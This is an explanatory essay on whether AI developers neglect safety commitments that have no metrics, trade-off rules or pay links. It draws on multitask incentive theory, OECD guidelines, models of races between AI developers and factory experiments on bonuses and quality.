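# Are safety commitments neglected at AI developers when they have no metrics and no link to pay?

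## What the claim says and what would count for or against it

A safety commitment is a public or written undertaking by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to do something, or refrain from something, for the sake of safety. Some critics of the AI industry expect these commitments to give way to business needs, because the developers have not set out how to measure them and nobody's pay depends on them. This expectation relies on a general theory that organisations neglect non-commercial objectives, which are goals adopted for reasons other than revenue or profit, when those objectives have no metrics and no link to pay. It also relies on a judgement that AI developers' safety commitments fit that description, and either the theory or the judgement could be wrong.

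In a hypothetical case, an AI developer plans to release a model on 1 March. It has promised in its published policy to test every model "thoroughly" for dangerous biological knowledge before release. In late February the testers see some worrying answers and ask for three more weeks. A rival has announced a similar model for 10 March, and a large customer intends to sign with whichever company ships first.

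The developer's promise has no metric, meaning a defined measure of whether the company has met the objective. One possible metric is the share of expert-written laboratory questions that the model answers correctly, with a limit above which the company does not release the model. The promise also has no trade-off rule, which the company would set in advance to establish which objective yields when two conflict, and who decides. It has no pay link, since nobody's salary, bonus, shares or promotion depends on the test, while the head of product earns a bonus if the model ships by the end of the quarter. The commercial pressure is the cost of keeping the promise, which here is three weeks of revenue, probably the contract, and second place in the market.

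Neglect here means delaying, underfunding, diluting or dropping committed safety work because it reduces commercial output. Giving the testers four days for that reason would be neglect. It would not be neglect if the managers cut the test to four days after discovering that a fault in it had produced the worrying answers. Outsiders usually can't distinguish the two cases because they see how long the test ran but not the reason.

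### Three claims in one

The view that missing metrics and pay links lead companies to neglect AI safety contains three separate claims:

- Objectives without a metric, a trade-off rule or a pay link usually lose when they conflict with commercial targets.
- They lose because those terms are missing.
- The safety commitments of AI developers are objectives of this kind.

Safety commitments that lack metrics and a link to pay may be neglected for some other reason. Managers who care little about an objective probably won't write a metric for it and will also give it up easily, so their indifference would explain both the missing metric and the neglect. The theory could also hold in factories and hospitals but not at AI developers, some of which have written down thresholds and stopping rules. Or the developers' promises could be as vague as the critics think but still be kept, because staff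 would resign or customers would leave if the company broke them.

Evidence for the pattern can come only from cases where a safety commitment conflicts with another goal, such as a release date. A year in which safety testing never delayed a release doesn't show what the company would do if it did. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made this point about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*: "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". These cases also need to be compared with conflicts involving objectives that have metrics and bonuses attached. If those objectives are overridden just as often, the lack of metrics and bonuses makes no difference. Evidence about the cause has to come from cases where somebody adds or removes either the metrics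 or the link to pay and changes nothing else, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than in a company.

Adding a metric and a link to pay might not cure neglect, even if their absence caused it. The developer in the example could tie a tenth of the product chief's bonus to the number of tests completed before launch, and the product team might then run many short, easy tests. These terms could also cure neglect that had another cause. For example, a large enough bonus for safety might outweigh pressure that came entirely from a rival.

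### Where the idea comes from

One source is the multitask problem in economics, which is the tendency of people with several duties to shift effort towards those their employer measures and rewards. Another is governments' long experience with companies they own. A state railway may have to serve a remote town at a loss and also balance its books, and its managers need to know which matters more.

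The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has issued guidelines on this since 2005. The current version, the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), does not bind governments. The OECD calls a non-commercial objective of this sort a "public policy objective". It advises the state to mandate each such objective through the proper authority, link it to the company's main line of business and disclose it to the public. It also advises the state to indicate its priorities and "clarify how inherent trade-offs shall be handled". The company should then report, with performance indicators, on how far it has met its objectives.

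The OECD also says that where a company carries out public service obligations, such as the loss-making line to the remote town, the state should identify their net cost, fund it separately and disclose it. It says executive pay should depend on performance, with targets that are preferably "quantifiable, transparent and auditable", though it accepts that qualitative targets are sometimes necessary. But it advises against performance pay for board members, because such pay could align them too closely with the executives they supervise and encourage short-term risks.

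These recommendations closely match the three missing terms, but they are weak evidence that the terms prevent neglect, because they record what governments agree is good practice. The OECD recommends costing and funding public service obligations mainly to keep competition fair between state and private companies, and it expects unclear or contradictory objectives to make owners either too passive or too meddlesome. Its closest statement to the present claim is that disclosing expectations "could also increase management's commitment to fulfilling them".

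The comparison with AI developers is also imperfect, because a state-owned company has an owner that wants the objective, sets it and can pay for it. An AI developer typically sets its own safety objective, chooses its own measure of success and bears the cost. The OECD warns against something similar in state-owned companies, which is "excessive autonomy" in setting objectives.

### What AI developers have undertaken

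AI developers make safety commitments mainly through pledges to governments, safety frameworks and corporate mission clauses. In July 2023, seven American developers voluntarily promised the White House, among other things, to test their systems before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models, and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR.

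Those protocols are safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In these published policies, a developer ties tests of dangerous capabilities to safeguards. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. Nine used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. On paper, many developers therefore have something like a metric and a trade-off rule. How well these work depends on whether anyone could tell that a model had crossed a threshold, and on who would give the order to stop.

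A mission clause is a statement of purpose in a company's charter or prospectus. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that the law requires to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The duty to balance does not settle which interest should give way when the two conflict. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the form is meant to prevent what happened at Twitter in 2022, when directors could not refuse Elon Musk's very high offer without breaching their duties to shareholders, even if they thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter gives directors more room to refuse, but it does not specify when they should. Experts also told Ortutay that Anthropic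 has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its first public sale of shares, uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and warns that the company cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

### Rival explanations

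Missing incentives are only one possible reason for a developer to drop a commitment. Roughly, the company keeps the commitment when *v* + *i* ≥ *c*, where *v* is how much the decision-makers value the commitment for its own sake, *i* is the extra incentive from metrics, trade-off rules and pay links, and *c* is the commercial cost of keeping it. If missing incentives are the reason, *i* is close to zero and a realistic increase in it would have changed the decision.

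Competition between firms works by changing *c*. A three-week delay does a developer little harm if every rival has to wait as well, but a great deal if one of them is about to launch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) takes Anthropic's position to be of this type, in that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. To tell competition from missing incentives, one would look for a change in rivalry while the terms stay the same. A developer that keeps an unmeasured, unrewarded commitment while it is far ahead, and drops it when a rival catches up, is responding to competition. If two developers face the same rivals, and the one with metrics and bonuses for safety keeps its commitment while the other drops it, incentives are the better explanation. The two explanations can also overlap.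 A competitor clause, which is a term in a safety framework that lets the developer relax a safeguard because of what rivals do, is a valid trade-off rule under which safety gives way.

Honest revision of a mistaken commitment is a change in *v*, because people stop valuing the old promise when they learn that a test measures the wrong thing or that they set a threshold in the wrong place. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, so a change of wording is not by itself evidence of neglect. The OECD asks governments to disclose any change in their ownership policy fully when they make it, with the reasons, and the same standard can be used here. An honest revision should rest on evidence that the company publishes and that would have persuaded it even if no launch were planned. Honest revisions should sometimes tighten requirements, and one that removes a safeguard against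 a real danger should replace it with another. If a company loosens a requirement in the week of a release without giving reasons, that looks like neglect. Timing alone is not enough to show it, because people also first examine a test closely when a release is approaching.

Companies may neglect a safety commitment because it costs too much. They will drop almost any objective if it becomes expensive enough, even one with an excellent metric and a bonus attached. Comparing cheap and expensive commitments would help test this explanation. If companies also let cheap ones lapse, such as publishing a report by a promised date, expense cannot be the reason, and missing incentives become a more likely one. If only the expensive ones lapse, with or without metrics and links to pay, cost explains the pattern. Separate funding of the kind the OECD recommends would provide another test. If a commitment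 recovers once it has its own budget, although nobody's pay or targets have changed, its cost was the reason for the neglect.

Safety may also be hard to measure at all, in which case nobody can build much *i*. The missing metric and the neglect would then have the same cause, and telling companies to write better metrics would not help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft defending its use of qualitative thresholds on the ground that the understanding of frontier AI risk is still "nascent and evolving". But two other developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Measuring also takes time, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Looking at safety work that is easy to count, such as staff, computing time or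 publication dates, is a good way to tell the explanations apart. If companies neglect countable work that nobody has set targets for, that points to missing incentives. If they meet all their countable targets and their models are no safer, the difficulty lies in measurement.

### Two positions on profit and safety

Some people who want AI to be safe argue that outsiders should treat AI developers as ordinary profit maximisers, whatever their founders believe. A developer has influence only if its models are among the best, the best models need enormous amounts of computing power, and the investors and technology companies that supply it expect a return. A developer that gave up large profits for safety would lose its computing power, its researchers would leave for companies that still had it, and a less scrupulous company would take its place. On this view, charters and safety frameworks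 last only until they become expensive, so public effort should go into regulation.

Anthropic's financial commitments give this argument some force. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts the company's computing agreements at $475 billion over the next decade, most of them impossible to cancel, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. A paper that Fortune (2026) describes also warns about attempts to enforce a mission from the boardroom. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned and the safety-minded directors lost their seats. Still, large bills do not necessarily make managers obey investors. Anthropic's public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion on hand. Investors with no vote have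 limited means of forcing a company with that much cash to drop a safeguard, although customers and rivals can still make the safeguard costly.

The opposing view is that being trustworthy can be good business. Unsafe products bring lawsuits and fines and drive customers away, so a developer may protect safety to protect its revenue. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus, as quoted by The New Republic, that dangerous abilities discovered only after release could force it "to withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". In the invented launch, a manager who took that risk seriously might grant the three weeks without any metric or bonus. The argument is strongest for harms that customers notice soon and can trace to the product, and much weaker for harms that fall on strangers, appear years later, or exceed anything the company could pay.

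Both positions hold that developers decide whether to keep safety commitments based on profit, but they differ on how often safety is profitable. A developer that kept a costly commitment with no prospect of recovering the money from customers, regulators or investors would be hard to explain under either position.

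## Economic theory: why unrewarded tasks lose attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard economic account of the multitask problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages. Earlier theory assumed that each employee had a single task and implied that employers should pay for results wherever they could measure them, but many employers do not. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that most jobs have several parts, and that paying for one part changes how much attention the employee gives to the others.

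One of their examples was the American dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover.

### The multitask model

An employer hires a worker who divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂. The employer gains a benefit *B* from the work, and the worker bears a personal cost *C*. The employer sees only a signal for each task, which equals the effort plus random noise with variance σ². If the variance is infinite, the employer cannot measure the task at all. Pay is linear, with a fixed sum plus a rate α₁ for each unit of the first signal and α₂ for each unit of the second.

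Noise makes bonuses expensive. A bonus on a noisy signal makes the worker's income depend partly on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want higher pay in return. If the two tasks don't affect each other, the best rate for a task is

α = *B*′ / (1 + *rC*″σ²)

where *B*′ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the task, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and *C*″ is how quickly further effort becomes more costly to the worker. The noisier the signal, the smaller the bonus should be. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to the Nobel prize that Holmström shared that year, adds that pay should draw on any further signal that carries information about what the worker did. A bonus for a year without a serious AI accident would be a poor safety bonus by this standard, because serious accidents are rare and most careless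 teams would collect it too.

The multitask problem appears when the worker's cost depends on total effort, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). Effort is then like the hours of one working day, in which an extra hour on either task makes the next hour on both more tiring. The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more. Since both tasks draw on the same total, that cost is the same for both, and a worker who does some of each must be earning the same rate on each:

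α₁ = *C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂) = α₂

If the employer raises α₁ above α₂, the worker shifts all their effort to the first task. If the employer cannot measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and the worker will do both tasks only if α₁ is also zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still makes some effort. They also assume that, up to that point, the worker will divide their time however the employer asks. From this they prove that a fixed wage beats any bonus when the unmeasurable task is essential, meaning that the job is worth nothing without it. In their example, a homeowner could offer a renovation contractor a bonus for finishing on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. With the bonus, the contractor puts everything into speed and the owner gets a worthless job. With a fixed fee, the contractor puts moderate effort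 into both speed and quality. The proof still works if the contractor doesn't mind risk, so the damage comes from misdirected effort and not from making pay depend on luck.

This argument assumes that the tasks compete with each other. If doing one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one, and the employer should pay a larger bonus than it otherwise would. Some safety work at an AI developer may help commercial work in this way, such as building tools for inspecting a model that also help engineers find faults that matter commercially, but a test that delays a release competes with commercial work.

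The assumption that tasks draw on a shared total fits computing power better than human effort. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides all its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety gets 5 percent in the reference case, so raising its share to 10 percent takes five percentage points from the other uses. Gan accepts that safety research can also advance capability, which would reduce the conflict. The model has a single planner and no employees, so it supports the assumption about resources but not the prediction about how people respond to pay.

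Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence from firms' contracts. Electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of similar restaurants owned by the chain typically had no explicit bonus. These contract choices fit the model, but they don't show what workers neglect. Later experiments have tested that directly.

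### A worked example

Suppose a manager at an AI developer does *p* units of product work and *s* units of safety work. The company pays *a* for each unit of product work and nothing for safety. The manager cares about safety, though, and values it at 6√*s*, so that the first few checks matter more than later ones. The personal cost of effort is (*p* + *s*)²/20. The manager therefore chooses *p* and *s* to maximise

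*ap* + 6√*s* − (*p* + *s*)²/20

The manager adds product work until the pay for one more unit, *a*, equals its effort cost, (*p* + *s*)/10, so total effort *p* + *s* is 10*a*. One more unit of safety work has the same cost and is worth 3/√*s* to the manager, so 3/√*s* = *a*, which gives *s* = 9/*a*².

When *a* rises from 1 to 3, the manager's total effort rises from 10 units to 30, but effort on safety falls from 9 units to 1 while effort on the product rises from 1 to 29. This happens even though the manager cares about safety as much as before. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, who has no preference between tasks, would have stopped doing safety work altogether.

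The company can fix this by also paying 2 for each unit of safety work. The manager then sets 3/√*s* + 2 equal to 3, which gives 9 units of safety work and 21 of product work. An enforceable rule that *s* must be at least 9 produces the same split. The bonus costs the company 18, while the rule requires no extra pay. But the rule leaves the manager 12 worse off than before, counting pay, the value placed on safety and the cost of effort, so the manager has a reason to evade it.

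Both the bonus and the rule require the company to measure *s*. Suppose instead that safety work has a visible part, such as the number of tests completed, and a hidden part, such as thinking about what the tests would miss. The manager values each part at six times its square root, and the company can pay only for the visible part.

| What the company pays for | Product work | Visible safety work | Hidden safety work |
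|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per unit of product work | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 per unit of product work and 2 per unit of visible safety work | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| 1.5 per unit of product work | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 per unit of product work, with product work capped at 7 units | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed pay only | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 per unit of visible safety work only | 0 | 24.7 | 1.3 |

Paying for visible safety work raises it from 1 to 9, while hidden work stays at 1. Product work still pays 3, so the manager does hidden work only as long as another unit of it is worth at least 3, and the new bonus doesn't change that. A company that looked only at its test count would record a ninefold improvement in safety. These numbers come from invented functions, but hidden work would not rise under any functions in which the burden of effort depends on the total across all tasks and each further unit of hidden work is worth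 less than the last.

### Remedies other than a bonus

Since an employer can't reward what it can't measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom look for ways to make the competing work less attractive. The simplest is to weaken the commercial incentive. In the example, halving the product rate from 3 to 1.5 raises hidden safety work from 1 to 4. It also cuts product work from 28 to 7, so a company might refuse. Under this remedy, a safety team would get fixed salaries and no launch bonus, as would managers outside the team whose decisions affect safety. Staff who also held shares that rose in value with every launch would still have a commercial incentive.

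Limiting competing activities can also protect work that is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer's ban on personal business during working hours should be strictest where the employee's main work is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom to make private telephone calls than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to work. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to poor measurement. An employer can limit a competing activity without measuring safety work, which it would have to do to enforce a rule requiring nine units of safety work. In the table, capping product work at 7 units raises hidden safety work to 4 even though the product rate stays at 3.

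An AI developer could apply this kind of constraint by setting a minimum testing period before any release, or by barring managers from lending safety testers to product teams in the weeks before a launch. In the hypothetical 1 March launch, a minimum period would have removed the reason to rush the biology tests, because finishing them early would not have brought the release forward, but the testers might still have used the time badly.

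Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to separate the jobs. In their model, an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. They find that one worker should take the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter workload, while the other takes the easily measured tasks, with stronger bonuses. The two should never share responsibility for a task, because the employer would then have to compensate both of them for the effect of luck on their pay. This counts against making safety everybody's duty instead of assigning it to particular people.

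The table suggests that a separate safety team might do more safety work, but that the company could lose this gain by tying the team's pay to a metric. A safety researcher with the manager's values and costs, no product work and fixed pay would do about 6 units each of visible and hidden safety work. If the company then paid the researcher 2 for each unit of visible work, visible work would rise to about 25 and hidden work would fall to 1.3. Because the researcher has no product work to cut, the extra visible effort comes partly out of hidden work. A metric tied to pay could therefore do more harm in a dedicated safety team than among managers with mixed duties.

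Separating tasks also has limits, as Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge. A factory cannot make one worker responsible for speed and another for quality if both depend on how the same person handles the same part. Engineers who train an AI model likewise regularly make choices that affect its safety, even if a separate team is responsible for safety. That team also needs chips and a say in release dates, so whoever controls these must still weigh safety against other goals.

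The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that a careful allocation of decision rights can substitute for performance pay when contracts for it are hard to write or enforce. A safety team with the right to delay a release, for example, would not have to prove the value of its work in advance. But whoever held that right would need a reason to use it, and a head of safety who reported to the head of product might have little reason to delay a release.

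### Conflicting objectives with no ranking

A right to delay is a form of trade-off rule. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the financial economist Michael Jensen argued that nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. Without a rule for how much of one objective to give up for another, he argued, a manager who must maximise profit, market share and staff welfare has no reasoned way to choose between them. Nobody can hold the manager to account either, because almost any decision serves one of the objectives.

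Jensen's argument does not by itself predict that safety will be neglected, because a manager with no ranking of goals could protect safety as easily as sacrifice it. His solution was for companies to rank everything by its effect on their total long-run market value, and he left harms to outsiders for governments to address. Under that rule, a developer would spend money on safety only until further spending stopped adding to the company's value. The rule would be clear and easy to apply, but it would leave out harm to most of a catastrophe's victims, except where that harm reduced the company's value.

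In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), law professor Eric Biber applied the multitask problem to public agencies with several legal duties. He argued that they systematically underperform on secondary goals that conflict with their main mission and are hard to measure. A forestry agency, for example, can count the timber it sells much more easily than it can measure the condition of wildlife habitat. Legislators can move a neglected goal to another agency, or give another agency power to check the first, but the conflict then continues between the agencies. Public agencies have no shareholders, so if they also neglect secondary goals, commercial pressure is not needed to explain the neglect.

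The management scholar Steven Kerr had described the same pattern without mathematics in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). One of his examples is that universities hope for good teaching but promote people for research. Kerr blamed a preference for objective criteria and for behaviour that is easy to see. He also blamed hypocrisy, since some organisations claim to hope for one thing but want what they reward. An AI developer that was hypocritical about safety in this way would not adopt a pay plan that rewarded safety work better. Kerr's article is mainly a collection of examples, so it doesn't show how common such hypocrisy is.

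### Staff who care about the objective

In the worked example, safety gets any attention only because the manager values it. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled workers like this in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). Their workers gain personally when a mission they share succeeds, and this motivates them as a bonus would. An organisation that recruits people who share its mission can therefore pay smaller bonuses and still get the work done. On this theory, the lack of a pay link for a safety team might reflect careful hiring rather than indifference. Such staff would also resist a change of mission, which might be inconvenient for a company trying to reform but would help protect a safety commitment from being weakened.

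A manager who valued safety at 18√*s*, three times as much as before, would do 9 units of safety work at a product rate of 3, with no safety bonus and no rule. But if the product rate rose to 9, safety work would fall back to 1. Motivation protects an unrewarded task only if it rises with the rewards for other tasks, and the rewards for a successful AI launch can be very large. The theory also applies to the people who decide how the work is done, and a devoted safety researcher can't make up for a launch date someone else chose.

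Rewards might also weaken people's existing motivation. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole described two ways this could happen. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the employer knows more about the job than the worker does, so the worker takes the offer of a bonus as bad news, for instance that the job is unpleasant or that the employer doubts the worker will do it willingly. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), people do good partly to be seen as good, by others and by themselves, and payment makes it harder to tell why they did it.

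Neither theory implies that every bonus backfires. If a bonus of 2 per unit of safety work lowered the manager's valuation from 6√*s* to 4√*s*, safety work would still rise from 1 to 4. If it lowered the valuation to 2√*s*, safety work would stay at 1 and the company would have paid for no improvement. If the company then cancelled the bonus and the motivation did not return, safety work would fall to about 0.1. A bonus is more likely to reduce hidden work, which loses motivation but earns no payment. If the manager valued visible and hidden work at 4√*s* each and only visible work earned the bonus, visible work would be 4 and hidden work about 0.4, less than half its level before the bonus.

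### Races between developers

In the discussion so far, the employer has wanted more safety work than it was getting. Models of races between AI developers treat each company as a single decision-maker, which rules out poor incentives for employees. The companies in these models may still neglect safety.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work on the way to a large prize. Unsafe work is faster and costs less, but it may end in a disaster that wipes out the gains of whoever took the risk. If unsafe work is twice as fast, the developers do better as a pair by working safely whenever the chance of disaster is above 50 percent. But developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, and safe work spreads among them only when the chance is above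 about 83 percent. Between those figures, the developers work unsafely even though both would gain from working safely. Voluntary commitments help in this model only when somebody punishes developers that break them.

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence. Adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

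Gan tries to put sizes on these pressures in a second paper. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each developer chooses how much computing power to spend on capability research and will accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative risk of catastrophe by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three developers and Gan's other figures, this comes to 8.3 percent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, each developer counting only a third of the risk it adds accounts for 0.5, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. Under a common rule binding all three, a month's delay would be worth accepting for a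 risk reduction of only 0.25 percent, because their relative positions would not change.

The resulting chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the common rule. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and set κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. When he starts from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, and the contest explains less of the gap.

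If a safety quota forces every developer in this model to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent. But the developers also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra computing power from customers, which offsets part of the safety gain. A perfectly measured and enforced safety target would therefore reduce the danger without reducing developers' incentive to hurry. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Because his model holds safety effort fixed unless he changes it, it explains why developers go too fast but not why they would cut a safety team's budget.

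Race models also suggest a different reason why some developers don't link pay to safety. The people who decide whether to reward safety would themselves lose out if the developer fell behind. A board that expects to need a quick launch has little reason to pay managers for delaying it. Competition could therefore cause both the missing pay link and the neglect of safety commitments.

The models differ on whether one careful company can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's calculations, when one developer cuts capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. This achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Gan also finds that rivals may speed up in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared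 with what each developer would have without the prize.

Competition does not always lead to a race, either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that it can make firms release too early, but can also make them delay so they can learn from a rival's experience. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit and can watch each other's progress. Both risk a disaster that would end their profits whenever the leader's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. The firms can race, or they can pace, with the leader pausing to let safety research catch up. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can be stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Patience, faster safety research and being able to see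 the rival's progress all favour pacing. If firms can hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them, a secret lead becomes more valuable and pacing is harder to sustain.

On this account, two developers that cared only about money, with no safety metrics and no pay tied to safety, could still keep a commitment to slow down if they believed the danger to themselves was large enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, suggests that the company that was behind would be more likely to break the commitment. Players responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

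## Experiments on workers with one rewarded and one unrewarded task

In the multitask model, a bonus for one task draws effort away from another that the employer cannot measure. Researchers can test this by giving a bonus to randomly chosen workers and secretly checking both groups' work on the unrewarded task. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a clear difference in that work is good evidence that the bonus caused it.

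### A quantity bonus in Chinese factories

For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and satellite navigation devices. The firms counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of the items, and did not record who had made the faulty ones.

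A session usually lasted three days. After a baseline day, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24 percent higher than baseline output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day the groups swapped. The bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay. Inspectors secretly examined every item and noted each worker's errors hour by hour.

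With the bonus, workers produced 16.2 percent more per hour than with the encouraging letter alone, and their defect rate (errors made divided by errors possible) was 72.4 percent higher. The defect rate was low throughout, averaging 0.9 percent at baseline, 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. On these simple averages, it was about a third higher with the bonus than with the letter. A gap that large would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time if the bonus had no effect.

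The larger figure comes from a statistical model that compares each worker with themselves and uses the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every record. They found that the size of this number did not affect their results, and that using the raw defect rate led to the same qualitative conclusions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the bonus lowered quality than of the size of the effect.

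Output still rose after subtracting defects. Whether the bonus is worthwhile for an employer depends on how much a defect costs. If each item can have only one defect, then at the average rates, a workshop that made 1,000 items with 12 defects would make 1,162 items with 18.6 defects after introducing the bonus. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the 162 extra items outweigh the 6.6 extra defects unless each defect costs more than about 25 times the value of an item. A faulty wall clock probably costs less than that, but a dangerous fault in an AI model could cost far more than the revenue from an early release.

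The baseline results also count against the simplest claim about neglect, that people neglect work whenever it is neither measured nor linked to pay. Before the experiment, nobody measured these workers' individual quality or paid them for it, yet they avoided more than 99 percent of possible errors. The tasks were easy, which must have helped. Still, quality fell when a competing task began to pay more, even though the lack of a metric and a link to pay was not new.

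Most of the change came from workers on a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29.0 percent and their defect rate by 97.0 percent. Among workers already paid by the piece, output rose by 3.7 percent and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) reported the same contrast in the published version of the study.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit, so the bonus could change little. Their model also allows a more worrying explanation, that the piece rate had already drawn effort away from quality before the inspectors arrived. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the firms chose how to pay their workers and the tasks differed between them. An AI developer whose staff already hold valuable shares could face the same difficulty. If it added a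 launch bonus and saw no change in safety work, it would not know whether launch incentives were harmless or had already drawn effort away from safety.

### When quality did not fall

Other experiments have found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is mainly because workers in many of these experiments knew their employer could see the unrewarded work. Hossain and List had earlier tested a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no sign that workers sacrificed quality.

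An experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* also fits this explanation. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees for submitting their reports before a deadline. The referees became faster without making worse recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, but they wrote slightly shorter reports to the authors, who did not know their names.

From such comparisons, Hong and colleagues conclude that an employer who can't pay for every part of a job should at least try to observe the unpaid parts, and perhaps publish what it finds, which would be a metric without a link to pay. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the bonus reduced quality, because no one randomly assigned whose work would be visible. Clock parts and referee reports also differ in other ways that could affect how carefully people work.

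Workers' beliefs about monitoring may matter as much as the monitoring itself. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) report experiments in which workers on a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage, the opposite of the usual prediction. They suggest that these workers did not know how well the employer could check quality and took the piece rate as a sign that it checked well. If so, the effect should fade once workers discover that nobody is checking, and the workers in Fujian already knew how little their employers inspected.

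People also put effort into unrewarded work because they care about it or feel well treated. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Slonim in which a generous flat wage improved the accuracy of data entry without changing its quantity. In another, by Hossain and Li, a high piece rate for quantity improved quality, although quality earned nothing. These workers seem to have taken more care in return for good pay. When Fryer and Holden paid pupils for academic performance, unrewarded results got worse among low achievers but not among high achievers. High achievers may care more about learning, or they may have found the paid work easier and had more effort to spare.

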